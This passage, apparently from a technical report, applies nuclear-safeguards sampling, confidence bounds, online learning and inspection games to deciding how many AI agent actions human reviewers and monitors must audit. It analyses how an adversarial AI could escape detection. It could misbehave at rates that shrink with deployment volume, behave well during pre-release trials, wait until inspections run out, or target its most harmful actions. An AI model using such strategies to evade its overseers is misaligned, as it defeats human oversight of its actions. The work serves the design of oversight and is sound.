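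The detection target need not be 90% everywhere, as the nuclear precedent also shows. Geist lists a 90% detection probability for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% for low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, and 20% for checks on the seals of those less dangerous materials. With m = 4 and 10,000 items, lowering the target from 90% to 50% cuts the sample from 4,377 to 1,592, and lowering it to 20% cuts the sample to 543. The agency also sets a time limit for detection, normally the time someone would need to turn the material into a weapon. An AI company similarly has to choose the period over which it counts N, n and m. If sabotage takes a quarter to do its damage, the 100 bad actions may be spread over the whole quarter, so the company should count both audits and actions over that whole quarter.

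### How far the inspectors' formula can be trusted

Mathematically, the formula is a very good approximation. It never understates the chance of a miss, so any error makes the sample slightly too large. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, compared it with a calculation from the exact probabilities. In every case relevant to safeguards, the exact sample size was the same or at most 3 items smaller. They recommend the exact calculation where each measurement is expensive, but a difference of 3 is negligible for a team choosing between hundreds and thousands of audits.

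The assumptions about the thief are more troublesome. The formula assumes that all containers in a group hold the same amount. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, examine what happens when amounts vary and the thief takes everything from as few containers as possible. Suppose that the average container holds 2 kg but a few hold 4 kg. The thief can then get 8 kg from two containers instead of four, and a sample of 438 out of 1,000 has only a 68% chance of including at least one of those two.

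AI actions vary far more in the harm they can do than containers of plutonium do. One command may delete a temporary file and the next may change who can read the model's weights. If a company calculates m from the average harm per action, its sample will be much too small for an adversary that misbehaves only when it can do the most harm. The company should instead calculate m from the most harmful actions available to an agent, or put those actions in a separate group with a larger sample.

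A thief can also take a little from many containers. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, by Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, describes how the agency allows for this. Inspectors treat a container as short only if the measurement falls more than three standard deviations below the declared amount, so that ordinary measurement error seldom raises an alarm. The agency calculates the detection probability for many ways of dividing the theft, from emptying a few containers to taking a little from many, and reports the lowest probability.

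We can apply their formula to the 2 kg containers. If the instrument has a standard deviation of 5%, inspectors who measure an empty container are certain to notice. But a thief could also get 8 kg by taking 5% from each of 80 containers, and inspectors would recognise each shortfall they measured with a probability of less than 2%. Measuring 438 of the 1,000 containers would then give about a 46% chance of detection, even though there are 80 bad containers instead of 4. In the terms used for AI audits, k has risen twentyfold but d has fallen by much more.

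The agency combines methods because more inspections with the same instrument are a poor remedy. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, describes a series of increasingly sensitive measurements on smaller and smaller samples, each meant to catch thefts too small for the previous one to detect. One plan in Geist's guide covers 200 items with 6 rough measurements, 3 measurements that can detect a partial loss, and 1 that can detect a very small loss.

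A review team can divide its hours in the same way. If the example team gave up 80 of its 480 daily fifteen-minute audits, it would free 20 hours a day, enough for four five-hour investigations. This is probably a bad trade against an agent that tries to steal weights, since a quick audit may be enough to recognise the attempt. It could be a good trade against subtle research sabotage if reviewers almost never recognise the flaw in a quick audit.

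### Dividing a budget between kinds of work

When a company's agents write code, run experiments and administer servers, the company may not know which kind of work is most likely to involve misbehaviour. Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty in a plant with several kinds of material. Under the IAEA manual, they calculate the sample size for each group of material separately, as if the whole significant quantity might disappear from that group alone.

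A thief gains nothing by taking a little from each group. Suppose the target is a 5% miss probability and the thief takes half the quantity from each of two groups. The chance of escaping notice in each group rises to the square root of 5%, or 22.4%, but the thief has to escape in both, and multiplying the two chances gives 5% again. The same holds for any other division. The manual tests three ways of spreading a theft across a plant with seven groups and 67,730 items, of which inspectors measure 994. The chance of missing the theft altogether is between 4.3% and 4.9% in all three.

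The manual also uses game theory to find the samples that work best against a thief who knows them and responds as well as possible. The results are almost identical. For example, the largest group gets 477 measurements instead of 475. A company using the approximate formula would divide its audits in proportion to each group's total potential for harm, which is the number of actions times the harm that one action can do. In the manual's plant, a group of 2,770 items gets only 3 measurements because each item holds less than half a kilogram of uranium, while a group of 12,000 items that hold 20 kg each gets 470.

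The cancellation requires that inspectors recognise every bad item and that the thief gain nothing by emptying whole containers. Bevill and colleagues drop both conditions in their example of an invented enrichment plant, where the inspectors' samples are fairly small. The thief's best plan is to take nearly everything from one 60 kg container of enriched uranium and the remaining fifth of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium, which gives an 11.2% chance of detection. They note that the worst case across several groups can never be better for the inspectors than the worst case in any one group, because a thief can always use only that group. A company that reports a catch probability for each type of agent should therefore not assume that the lowest figure also holds for the whole company.

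### What a clean result shows

Suppose the example team audits 480 actions in a day and finds no misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour rate were r, the chance of a clean day would be about exp(−480r). That chance is 5% when 480r is about 3, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/480, or 0.625%. For n audits that find nothing, the limit is 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a guide for engineers who run pass-fail tests, extends the rule to other levels of confidence. If p is the failure rate to be ruled out, 1/p clean tests give 63% confidence, 2/p give 86% and 3/p give 95%. The rule slightly overestimates the number of tests needed. For ruling out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence, it gives 300, while the exact answer is 299.

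A limit on the rate implies a limit on the number of bad actions, and that number depends on volume.

| Actions a day (N) | Bad actions still plausible after one clean day | Daily average still plausible after 30 clean days |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 62 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 625 | 21 |
| 1 million | 6,250 | 208 |
| 10 million | 62,500 | 2,083 |

In every row, the team reports that it audited 480 actions and found no misbehaviour. That result is consistent with up to 62 bad actions at the lowest volume and up to 62,500 at the highest.

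Thirty clean days amount to 14,400 audits, which lower the limit on the rate of bad actions to 0.021%. But at 10,000 actions a day, the limit on the number of bad actions among the month's 300,000 is still 62, the same as for a single day. Auditing for longer therefore helps a company estimate how often its agents misbehave, but doesn't help it rule out a handful of grave acts. To be 95% confident that there were at most 3 bad actions in a day, the team would need 5,272 clean audits out of 10,000, or about 5.3 million out of 10 million. *A Formula for Determining Sample Size in Hypergeometric Sampling*, a US government technical report, derives bounds on the sample size for this kind of guarantee, in which a clean sample limits the number of defective items left in a lot.

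Here, "95% confidence" means that if the rate were 0.625% or higher, at most about 5% of days would be clean. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the rate is below that limit. A team working 250 days a year at a rate of exactly 0.625% would have about 12 clean days, and a company that published only those days would mislead readers. The team should fix the period and the number of audits before anyone sees the results.

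How much a clean day should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before it. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the agents never misbehave and that 1% of their actions are bad. After 480 clean audits, the probability of the second possibility drops from 50% to less than 1%. If the alternative is instead a rate of 0.1%, its probability drops only to 38%. If the alternative is a single bad action among 10 million, its probability stays within a few thousandths of a percentage point of 50%, so the day's audits gave the manager almost no evidence even though the reviewers did everything right.

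The limit also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad action they audit. If their hit rate is d, the limit becomes 3/(nd). With d at 0.5 that is 1.25%, so as many as 125 bad actions among 10,000 are plausible. A company can estimate d by adding planted cases to the review stream, but the rule of three applies there too, so a reviewer who recognises all 10 planted cases could still miss a substantial share of real ones. If reviewers can't recognise a certain trick, no number of clean audits can show that agents rarely use it.

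The sample is still useful if the team recognises one bad action among the 480, though the 95% upper limit on the rate rises from 0.625% to about 0.99%. If the misbehaviour is grave, the company would by then be investigating that action, and the estimate of the rate would matter less.

### Using audits to correct the system

When harm builds up slowly, an audit can help correct the agent as well as raise an alarm. Reviewers can record what was wrong with an action and what the agent should have done, and the company can train the agent on their judgements. The number of audits then determines how quickly the agent improves.

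Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* describes the conditions for this. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only the average matters, over a period that is long compared with the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The AI must also be unable to corrupt its own training or seize control before the next correction. Under these conditions developers don't have to foresee every failure. The agents may do badly for a while on a new kind of task, but retraining on the new cases fixes the problem before the losses add up to much.

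Christiano also gives a formal version. Let ρ be the largest loss one decision can cause, and let L be the delay, counted in decisions, before training on a decision can affect the system. The goal is to keep the total loss over N decisions, compared with an aligned model, to at most a constant times ρL√N. If N grows a hundredfold, √N grows tenfold, so the limit on average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The goal is worthwhile only if ρL, the damage the system can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake.

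The argument that training could reach this goal starts by splitting the total loss into steps. Each step compares the system's decision with the one an aligned model would have made, assuming aligned decisions from then on, and these differences add up to the total loss. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts a model slightly after each example. Mathematicians have proved that its total error grows only as √N for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the best solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano argues that a similar bound should hold if the comparison is with the best model that training can find, and that the experiments he knows of broadly agree. This is a reasonable conjecture, but a company could not present it as a guarantee in a safety report.

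The argument also assumes that every decision gets a score, but the example team scores only 480 a day. Research on "label-efficient prediction" deals with this case. A label is feedback that shows how good each available choice would have been. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) determines the best possible performance when the learner can ask for only a fixed number of labels.

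*Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, describes the game and gives the proofs. A learner makes N decisions, following one of J strategies each time. Each decision has a loss between 0 and 1, which an opponent may set as unfavourably as it likes. After each decision the learner may request a label, but it can request at most n labels overall. Its excess error is its total loss minus the total loss of the single strategy that was best in hindsight.

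The learner's method is simple. It gives each strategy a weight, all equal at the start, and picks strategies at random in proportion to their weights. After each decision it requests a label with probability n/N. When it gets one, it reduces the weight of each strategy according to the cost that the strategy would have incurred, multiplied by N/n. If the learner sees one decision in 21, each label thus counts 21 times, which makes the estimated costs correct on average. The expected excess error is then at most

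N × √(2 ln J / n)

Dividing by N bounds the average excess error per decision by √(2 ln J / n), which depends on the number of labels but not the number of decisions.

No method can do much better. The proof for two strategies uses a coin with a bias of about 1/(4√n) in an unknown direction. After n labelled tosses, the learner still has at least a 28% chance of guessing the direction wrongly, and a wrong guess raises its expected error on every toss, labelled or not. The average excess error in the worst case is therefore at least 0.14/√n.

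For two strategies and the team's 480 labels, the guarantee limits the average excess error to 5.4% of the largest possible loss on a single decision, and no method can guarantee less than 0.64%. These percentages are the same at every volume, so the totals grow in proportion to the number of decisions. At 10,000 decisions, the total excess is at most 537 times the largest possible loss on a single decision, and no method can guarantee a total below 64 times that loss. At 10 million decisions, these multiples rise to about 537,000 and 64,000. A fixed team can therefore keep average quality from getting worse as volume grows a thousandfold, but the total harm from the remaining errors still grows with volume.

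Time helps more here than it did with grave acts, because labels accumulate. After 100 days the team has 48,000 of them, and the guaranteed limit on the average excess falls from 5.4% to 0.54%. At 10 million decisions a day, that limits the total excess over the 100 days to about 5.4 million, instead of the 54 million it would be if the average limit stayed at 5.4%. But if the company replaces its model every few months, some of the old labels may no longer apply, and the team would have to collect new ones to regain part of the improvement.

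The same number of labels gives a tighter guarantee under easier conditions. If one of the strategies never makes a mistake, the textbook's bound on the excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (Mitra and Gopalan, 2019) obtains a smaller bound when each strategy's losses change little over time. In its example with a million decisions and 1,000 labels, the bound on total excess loss falls from about 32,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants. This result requires the opponent to fix the losses in advance, so it suits a stable stream of routine work better than an agent that reacts to what the reviewers do.

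Audits can also help when they happen before the agent acts. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), the learner can query the best choice before committing to one, as when a reviewer corrects an action before the agent carries it out. When the learner chooses between two strategies, this gives a better guarantee than the ordinary one only above roughly 520 queries for 10,000 decisions, or 52,000 for 10 million. Over a single day, the example team's 480 audits are slightly too few at its lowest volume and far too few at its highest.

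All these bounds assume that the labels are right. Reviewers who mistake sabotage for sloppiness would train the system to sabotage more discreetly. The bounds also assume that the opponent acts before it knows whether a label will follow, so agents must not be able to predict which of their actions people will audit. Finally, the bounds limit only the learner's excess error over the best available strategy. If every available version of a model withholds its best research ideas, the learner can have no excess error while the research still suffers.

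Christiano's essay describes a world where every large change has to happen in small pieces over thousands of days. No single decision is dangerous there, but things can still go badly wrong if people can't understand the pieces. Similarly, a company can meet the low-stakes condition by limiting what any one action can do, but it would still need reviewers who can recognise a bad action. One reader commented under the essay that existing techniques have largely solved the low-stakes problem, but Christiano's example suggests more caution.

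## When an adversary acts more rarely as deployment lengthens

The sample sizes above are based on a misbehaviour rate, or a number of bad actions, that doesn't depend on what reviewers do. An adversary trying to escape detection may be able to choose both. If it expects a long deployment, it can act so rarely that a review team of fixed size almost never opens a transcript containing a bad action, and still expect to act at some point.

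Failures that nobody intends are easier to anticipate, because a developer can sometimes forecast them from a small test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each query in a test set was to get an unwanted answer from a model, such as instructions for making chlorine gas. Many queries that the model nearly always refused still had a small chance of getting one. The highest of these chances rose predictably as the number of queries grew, so the researchers fitted a line to the ten riskiest test queries and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true figure.

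The forecast assumes that test queries resemble deployment queries. That seems reasonable for a careless model, but it fails for an adversary that acts only in circumstances missing from the test, because the riskiest test queries give no sign of those circumstances.

### A rate that shrinks with volume

Suppose each action is bad with probability r = c/N, where c is fixed. The expected number of bad actions is then c whatever N is, so the chance that a fixed team catches at least one falls towards zero as N grows, just as it does when the number of bad actions is fixed. With c = 10 and perfect audits, the example team's chance of catching at least one bad action on a given day is 38% at 10,000 actions, 4.7% at 100,000, 0.48% at 1 million and 0.048% at 10 million.

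An adversary can also use the extra volume to do more harm at the same risk. If it accepts a 5% chance of being caught each day, it can take about 1 bad action a day at the lowest volume, 11 at the next, then 107, and 1,069 at the highest. When volume grows a thousandfold and the review team stays the same size, the adversary can do the same harm at a thousandth of the risk, a thousand times the harm at the same risk, or anything in between.

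### When all the audits come before deployment

Some companies audit a model heavily before release and much less afterwards. Suppose that the team audits m actions in a trial, the company then deploys the model for N actions without further audits, and each action has the same probability p of being bad in both phases. The adversary succeeds if the trial is clean and it then takes at least one bad action. The chance of this is

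(1 − p)^m × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

A very low p makes a clean trial likely but may mean that the adversary never acts. A high p has the opposite effect. To find the worst case for the auditor, write x for 1 − p, which turns the expression into x^m − x^(m+N). Its slope is zero when

x^N = m / (m + N)

Let R be N/m, the ratio of deployment length to trial size. At the value of p that most favours the adversary, the chance of at least one bad action in deployment is R/(1 + R), the chance of a clean trial is (1 + R)^(−1/R), and the adversary's chance of success is their product. This product depends only on R, so a trial ten times as large gives no more protection if the deployment is also ten times as long.

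| N/m | Expected bad actions in deployment | Chance of a clean trial | Chance of at least one bad action in deployment | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| 10 | 2.4 | 78.7% | 90.9% | 71.5% |
| 100 | 4.6 | 95.5% | 99.0% | 94.5% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

If the example team spends 30 days on the trial, it makes 14,400 audits. A deployment of 10,000 actions a day takes 144 days to reach 100 times that many actions, or 1.44 million. At 10 million actions a day, it takes less than three and a half hours.

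To keep the worst case below 5%, the trial would need about seven times as many audits as the deployment has actions. Auditing 95% of the deployment's own actions would give the same protection against a single bad action. The trial needs so many more audits because the deployment's bad action happens after the trial ends, so the team can only catch a similar one among the actions it audits during the trial.

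If reviewers recognise only a share d of the bad actions they audit, the ratio N/m becomes N/(dm), which is twice as large when d = 0.5. The analysis also assumes that the adversary can't tell the trial from the deployment. If it can, it behaves well throughout the trial, and the number of audits makes no difference.

The worst case requires the adversary to know roughly how long the deployment will last. It may not know this, but its ignorance helps the auditor less than one might hope. If the true ratio is 100, an adversary that estimates the length correctly succeeds 94.5% of the time. One that expects a deployment ten times too long acts too rarely and succeeds about 50% of the time. One that expects a deployment ten times too short acts too often, but still succeeds about 79% of the time.

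### When audits continue throughout

If the team samples the deployment itself, each bad action has a chance nd/N of a catch and escapes with probability 1 − nd/N. An adversary that keeps acting until the first catch is like someone who keeps rolling a die until a six comes up. The average number of bad actions that get through before the first catch is

N/(nd) − 1

| Actions a day (N) | Chance that one bad action escapes, d = 1 | Bad actions before the first catch, d = 1 | Bad actions before the first catch, d = 0.5 |
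|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95.2% | 20 | 41 |
| 100,000 | 99.52% | 207 | 416 |
| 1 million | 99.952% | 2,082 | 4,166 |
| 10 million | 99.9952% | 20,832 | 41,666 |

These are averages, and individual cases vary widely. At 10,000 actions a day with perfect audits, the first catch comes by the 15th bad action about half the time, but in one case out of twenty, at least 61 bad actions get through before the first catch.

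Acting more slowly delays the first catch but doesn't let more bad actions through before it, because the adversary's pace does not appear in the formula. At the lowest volume, an adversary that acts once a day can expect about three weeks before a catch, and one that acts once a month can expect about 21 months. Both get about 20 bad actions through. At the highest volume, an adversary that acts once a day could continue for 57 years on average before being caught, much longer than any company will use the same model.

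*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula for audits of companies that hold personal data. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and recognises a deficient one with probability 0.8. The chance of catching a particular deficiency is 32% in one year and 68.6% over three. The paper concludes that better detection or better targeting helps more than extra auditors. But in the formula, doubling the probability of recognising a deficiency has the same effect as doubling the number of inspections, so the advice depends on which is cheaper.

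A deficient control also stays in place until the next audit, whereas a bad action happens once. A team could get another chance to catch past bad actions by drawing some of its sample from old transcripts. But with only 480 audits a day, each old transcript it reviews takes the place of a new one.

### How much a catch has to cost

So far, this report has assumed that the adversary keeps acting whatever the risk. An inspection game, the standard mathematical model of this conflict, also accounts for what the adversary would lose if caught. In this game, an inspector with limited resources faces a second player who is supposed to follow a rule but would gain by breaking it.

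In the simplest version, which Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, set out, the players choose once and at the same time. A violator gains l if the violation succeeds and pays f if the inspector catches it. The inspector inspects with probability q and recognises a violation with probability λ. Violating is therefore worth

(1 − λq) × l − λq × f

This is zero when q = l / (λ(l + f)). At any lower q, violating pays.

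The threshold is a share of actions, and a fixed number of reviews covers a smaller share as deployment grows. For a review team, q is the audited fraction n/N and λ is the hit rate d. Rearranging the formula shows that a bad action stops being worthwhile only if the adversary's loss from being caught is more than N/(nd) − 1 times its gain from a success. This is the same number as in the table above because it is how many successes the adversary gets for each catch. With perfect audits, the loss must be about 20 times the gain at 10,000 actions a day and about 20,800 times the gain at 10 million.

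It is hard to say how much an AI loses by being caught. If the company shuts down every copy of the model, the loss could be enormous for an adversary with long-term aims. But an adversary that expects retraining to change its aims next month anyway has little to lose by acting now.

A harsher penalty for misbehaviour may also lead the inspector to inspect less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies an inspection game to one AI that solves problems and another that audits the solutions. At equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, a larger penalty lowers the probability of an audit. The probability of aligned behaviour depends only on what the auditor stands to gain or lose. Economists call this the paradox of penalties. A harsher penalty deters violators at first, so inspections find too little to justify their cost. The inspector then cuts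 them back, and violations return to their old level. In laboratory experiments, harsher punishment did reduce inspection, but offenders responded to it more than the theory predicts, so the paradox is probably weaker in practice. It is still a risk for a company that promises to shut down any misbehaving model and then relies on that promise to employ fewer reviewers.

### Dresher's inspection game

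An adversary in a long deployment can wait for a good moment to act, which a model with a single choice leaves out. Melvin Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962) studies this problem for an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests.

The rest of this discussion uses the notation of *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016), where n is the number of periods and m is the number of inspections. Dresher's game has the following rules.

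- In each period, the inspector decides whether to use one of the remaining inspections, and the violator decides whether to act. Neither sees the other's choice in advance.
- The violator may act at most once in the whole game, and learns of each inspection after it happens.
- An inspection in the same period as the violation always catches it.
- The violator gets 1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a caught one and 0 for never acting. The inspector gets the opposite.

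Let V(n, m) be the violator's expected payoff when both sides play as well as they can. If no inspections remain, the violator acts safely, so V(n, 0) = 1. If an inspection remains for every period, it never acts, so V(n, n) = 0. In all other cases, one period leads either to an end or to a smaller version of the same game. The violator's payoffs are:

| | Violator acts | Violator waits |
|---|---|---|
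| Inspector inspects | −1 | V(n − 1, m − 1) |
| Inspector does not inspect | 1 | V(n − 1, m) |

An inspector has one inspection to use over two periods and uses it in the first with probability p. The violator gains 1 from an uncaught violation, loses 1 if caught, and gets 0 for staying legal. Violating in the first period is therefore worth (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. Waiting is worth p, because the violator can act safely in the second period if the inspection has been used, and must stay legal if it has not. The inspector does best by making the two values equal, at p = 1/3, which gives the violator an expected payoff of 1/3 either way.

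Here p is not 1/2 because after an early inspection the violator knows the rest of the game is safe. If the violator couldn't see inspections, the inspector could pick either period with equal probability and hold the violator's payoff to zero. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) compares the two versions for general payoffs and finds that seeing the inspections always helps the violator. It also shows that no penalty, however large, reduces the violator's payoff in this two-period game to zero. If the gain is 1 and the penalty is b, the payoff is 1/(2 + b).

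For any number of periods, the solution is

V(n, m) = C(n − 1, m) / (C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m))

where C(n, m) is again the number of ways to choose m things from n. For two periods and one inspection this gives 1/(1 + 2), the same 1/3.

In a long game, the formula becomes very simple. Let a be the inspected fraction m/n, and suppose that it is below one half. The numerator C(n − 1, m) equals (1 − a) × C(n, m). In the denominator, C(n, m) is the largest term, and each earlier term is roughly a/(1 − a) times the one after it. The terms therefore add up to about C(n, m) × (1 − a)/(1 − 2a). Dividing the numerator by this sum gives

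V ≈ 1 − 2a

If a quarter of periods are inspected, the exact payoff falls from 0.6 for 4 periods to 0.568 for 8, 0.536 for 20 and 0.521 for 40, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of periods grows. When a is above one half, the payoff tends to zero.

A violator who acts at a random moment and can't see any inspections succeeds with probability 1 − a and fails with probability a, so the expected payoff is also 1 − 2a. Watching the inspector therefore helps a violator a lot in a short game and hardly at all in a long one. This means the long-game formula can also be used for AI audits, where an agent usually can't see which of its past actions someone has reviewed. If each action counts as a period, the adversary's payoff is about 0.904 out of a possible 1 when the example team audits 480 of 10,000 actions, and 0.9999 when it audits 480 of 10 million.

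Dresher's game sets the penalty equal to the gain. With a penalty of b times the gain, the same calculation gives 1 − a(1 + b), which reaches zero when a is 1/(1 + b). This is also the threshold in the one-off game with perfect inspections, so over a long deployment, letting the violator choose when to violate hardly changes how much inspection is needed to deter it.

### Several violations instead of one

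Von Stengel's version allows up to k violations, each with its own reward. For example, the violator might steal nuclear material in several thefts, with the largest reward coming from the last theft because it completes a bomb. The game ends when the violator is caught, but the violator keeps the rewards from earlier violations.

An inspector normally doesn't know what happened in the periods without inspections, and so doesn't know how many violations have already happened. Von Stengel proves that the inspector doesn't need to know, because the best inspection probabilities are the same for any number of intended violations and any rewards. With three periods and one inspection, the inspector should inspect in the first period with probability 1/4, whether the violator intends one violation or two. The violator's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4 if it intends two.

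The result holds only if the penalty for each violation is proportional to the reward at stake. An AI company may not meet this condition. If it retires a model for any proven misbehaviour, the penalty is the same for a trivial act as for the last step of a theft. The best audit rate then depends on how far the adversary has progressed, which reviewers can't see.

If a catch ends the game but carries no further penalty, and every violation is worth 1, a violator that acts as often as possible commits an average of (n − m)/(m + 1) violations before it is caught, where n is the number of periods and m the number of inspections. For 480 inspections in 10,000 periods, that is 9,520/481, or 19.8, which agrees with the 20 bad actions in the earlier table.

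Some companies might well keep using a model after catching it misbehaving. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis analyse a similar case, in which a firm has truckloads of toxic waste to get rid of. Legal disposal costs half a unit per load. Dumping a load in the river is free unless an inspector is watching that day, in which case the firm pays one unit and carries on. Suppose the firm has 20 loads and 20 days, and the inspector can watch on only one day. The inspector's best plan is to watch on the first day with probability 1/2. Even against this plan, the firm expects to lose slightly less than 1 unit in total, compared with 10 units for disposing of everything legally, because one inspection can lead to at most one fine. If audits led only to the correction of the actions caught, they would restrain an AI adversary about as weakly.

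### Publishing the plan

An inspector can announce the inspection probabilities in advance and commit to them. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes it as a natural fit for inspections, since a violator can hardly announce its own plans.

Commitment is useful when catching a violation also hurts the inspector, as when a company learns that its model is scheming. Suppose that a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one. In the game with two periods and one inspection, where the violator's penalty equals its gain, the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3. Without commitment, the violator acts in the first period with probability 2/3. It succeeds with probability 5/9 and is caught with probability 2/9.

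Now suppose that the inspector publishes the probability of 1/3 and lets a verifiable random device make the choice. The violator is indifferent between acting and waiting, but it waits because an announcement slightly above 1/3 would make waiting strictly better. If the device uses up the inspection in the first period, the violator acts safely in the second. Otherwise it never acts. It now succeeds with probability 1/3 instead of 5/9, and the inspector never catches it. The violator's expected payoff is unchanged, while the inspector's expected loss halves from 2/3 to 1/3.

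Von Stengel shows that, in general, a violator facing a published plan of this kind complies while inspections remain and commits the violation once they have run out. This creates two practical problems for a company that wants to copy the idea.

If a review plan succeeds in deterring an adversary, the audits find no misbehaviour. After a year of clean results, a manager will be tempted to move the reviewers to other work, and an adversary that expects the manager to give in has no reason to hold back. The commitment to keep reviewing therefore has to cover years in which the audits find nothing.

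The other problem is that the inspections can run out before the game ends, and they nearly always do in a long game with a small inspected fraction. If the penalty equals the gain, the chance of an eventual violation under the published plan is again about 1 − 2a, which is 90% for the example team at 10,000 actions a day. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix an overall frequency of inspections instead of a total number, so that there is never a safe period. An AI company has an easier solution, because its reviewers work from records. It can draw 480 actions at random from the complete log after the day ends. Every action then has the same chance of being audited when the agent takes it. The company can publish the number of audits and the method of selection, but must keep the selection unpredictable.

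How well an announced inspection plan deters violations depends on the stakes. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, argue that under reasonable assumptions the inspected party complies when the inspector announces its procedure in advance, even if inspections sometimes raise false alarms. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example where this can fail. The inspector has one inspection for two periods, the violator can't see it, and the penalty for being caught is 10. When a successful violation is worth 4 or 6, the inspector can choose a false alarm rate at which the violator complies. When it is worth 12, no such rate exists. Their inspector checks half of all periods, whereas the example team audits at most 4.8% of actions, so the company could expect a published plan to deter only violations whose gain is very small compared with the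 penalty for being caught.

### What holds such an adversary back

The argument that a fixed team's catch probability falls towards zero assumes that an adversary can keep the number of bad actions small. Whether it can depends on its goal. Spoiling one safety experiment takes about the same number of subtle bugs whatever the company's size, so the bugs become harder to catch as the company grows. Holding back a whole research programme takes more sabotage as the programme grows. If the adversary has to corrupt 1% of the work, the misbehaviour rate stays at 1% and growth no longer lowers the chance of catching it, provided that reviewers can recognise the sabotage they audit.

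A lower rate also means less harm per action on average. If an adversary commits ten minor acts of sabotage in 10 million actions, the team will almost certainly miss them all, but they may do the company little harm.

Waiting also carries a risk for the adversary, because the company may replace it before it acts. A model that intends to act about three times during a deployment, but is replaced after a tenth of the expected time, has only a 26% chance of having acted at all. The company may also find better ways to examine the model while it waits. After the adversary acts, however, a delay in detection can benefit it. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, model an inspector whose loss grows in proportion to the time between a violation and its detection. A hidden account that gives an agent continuing access to a server fits this model, while a completed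 theft of weights does not, since most of the damage occurs at once. A company could detect the hidden account sooner by having reviewers check the current state of its systems as well as past actions, because the account remains in place.

The copies of a model also share the consequences when one is caught. The 20 bad actions that get through at the lowest volume are a total for all copies, so running more copies doesn't multiply the number. Catching one act may also expose earlier ones, so an adversary might lose far more from being caught than it gained from any single act. When reviewers audit only a small fraction of actions, deterrence requires the loss to be that much larger than the gain. At the highest volumes, though, even this loss may be far too small to deter the adversary.

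Finally, an adversary has to be capable of acting so rarely. *Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (2026) found that some leading models of 2025 could keep to very low action rates when instructed to. However, the actions were harmless stand-ins, the best results depended on visible reasoning, and the models failed when they had to work out the rate unaided. Models have improved quickly since, so an auditor should not rely on this weakness for long. A low rate also doesn't always take skill. An agent that misbehaves only in an unusual situation, such as when it sees a particular kind of password, will have a low misbehaviour rate because the situation is rare. A random sample of its actions will miss the misbehaviour as often as it would if the agent were deliberately keeping to the same rate.

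## Using a monitor to decide which actions people review

A fixed team that audits at random has almost no chance of finding a handful of bad actions among millions. Without more reviewers, the team can only improve its chances by choosing better which actions to read. A monitor can automatically score every action for suspicion, and reviewers can then read those with the highest scores. How much this helps depends on how well the monitor separates bad actions from the most suspicious-looking harmless ones, which gets harder as deployment grows.

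### Reviewing the highest scores

Suppose the example team ranks each day's actions by score and audits the top 480. Nearly all actions are harmless, so the cut-off is the score that about 480 harmless actions exceed. The false alarm rate is then about n/N, which is 4.8% at 10,000 actions a day and 0.0048% at 10 million. A bad action that outscores 99% of harmless actions is reviewed at 10,000 actions a day, when about 100 harmless actions rank above it, but not at 10 million, when about 100,000 do.

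To put numbers on this, assume that the scores of harmless actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that the scores of bad actions follow the same curve shifted upwards. Let g be the gap between the two averages and t the height of the cut-off above the harmless average, both in standard deviations. The share of bad actions that reach a reviewer is

share = 1 − Φ(t − g), where t satisfies 1 − Φ(t) = n/N

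Here Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. At 10,000 actions a day, the cut-off t is 1.66. If the gap is 3, the average bad action scores 1.34 standard deviations above the cut-off, and 91% of bad actions score above it.

| Actions a day (N) | Cut-off (t) | Random audits | Monitor with a gap of 1 | Monitor with a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
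| 10,000 | 1.66 | 4.8% | 25% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 2.59 | 0.48% | 5.6% | 66% |
| 1 million | 3.30 | 0.048% | 1.1% | 38% |
| 10 million | 3.90 | 0.0048% | 0.19% | 18% |

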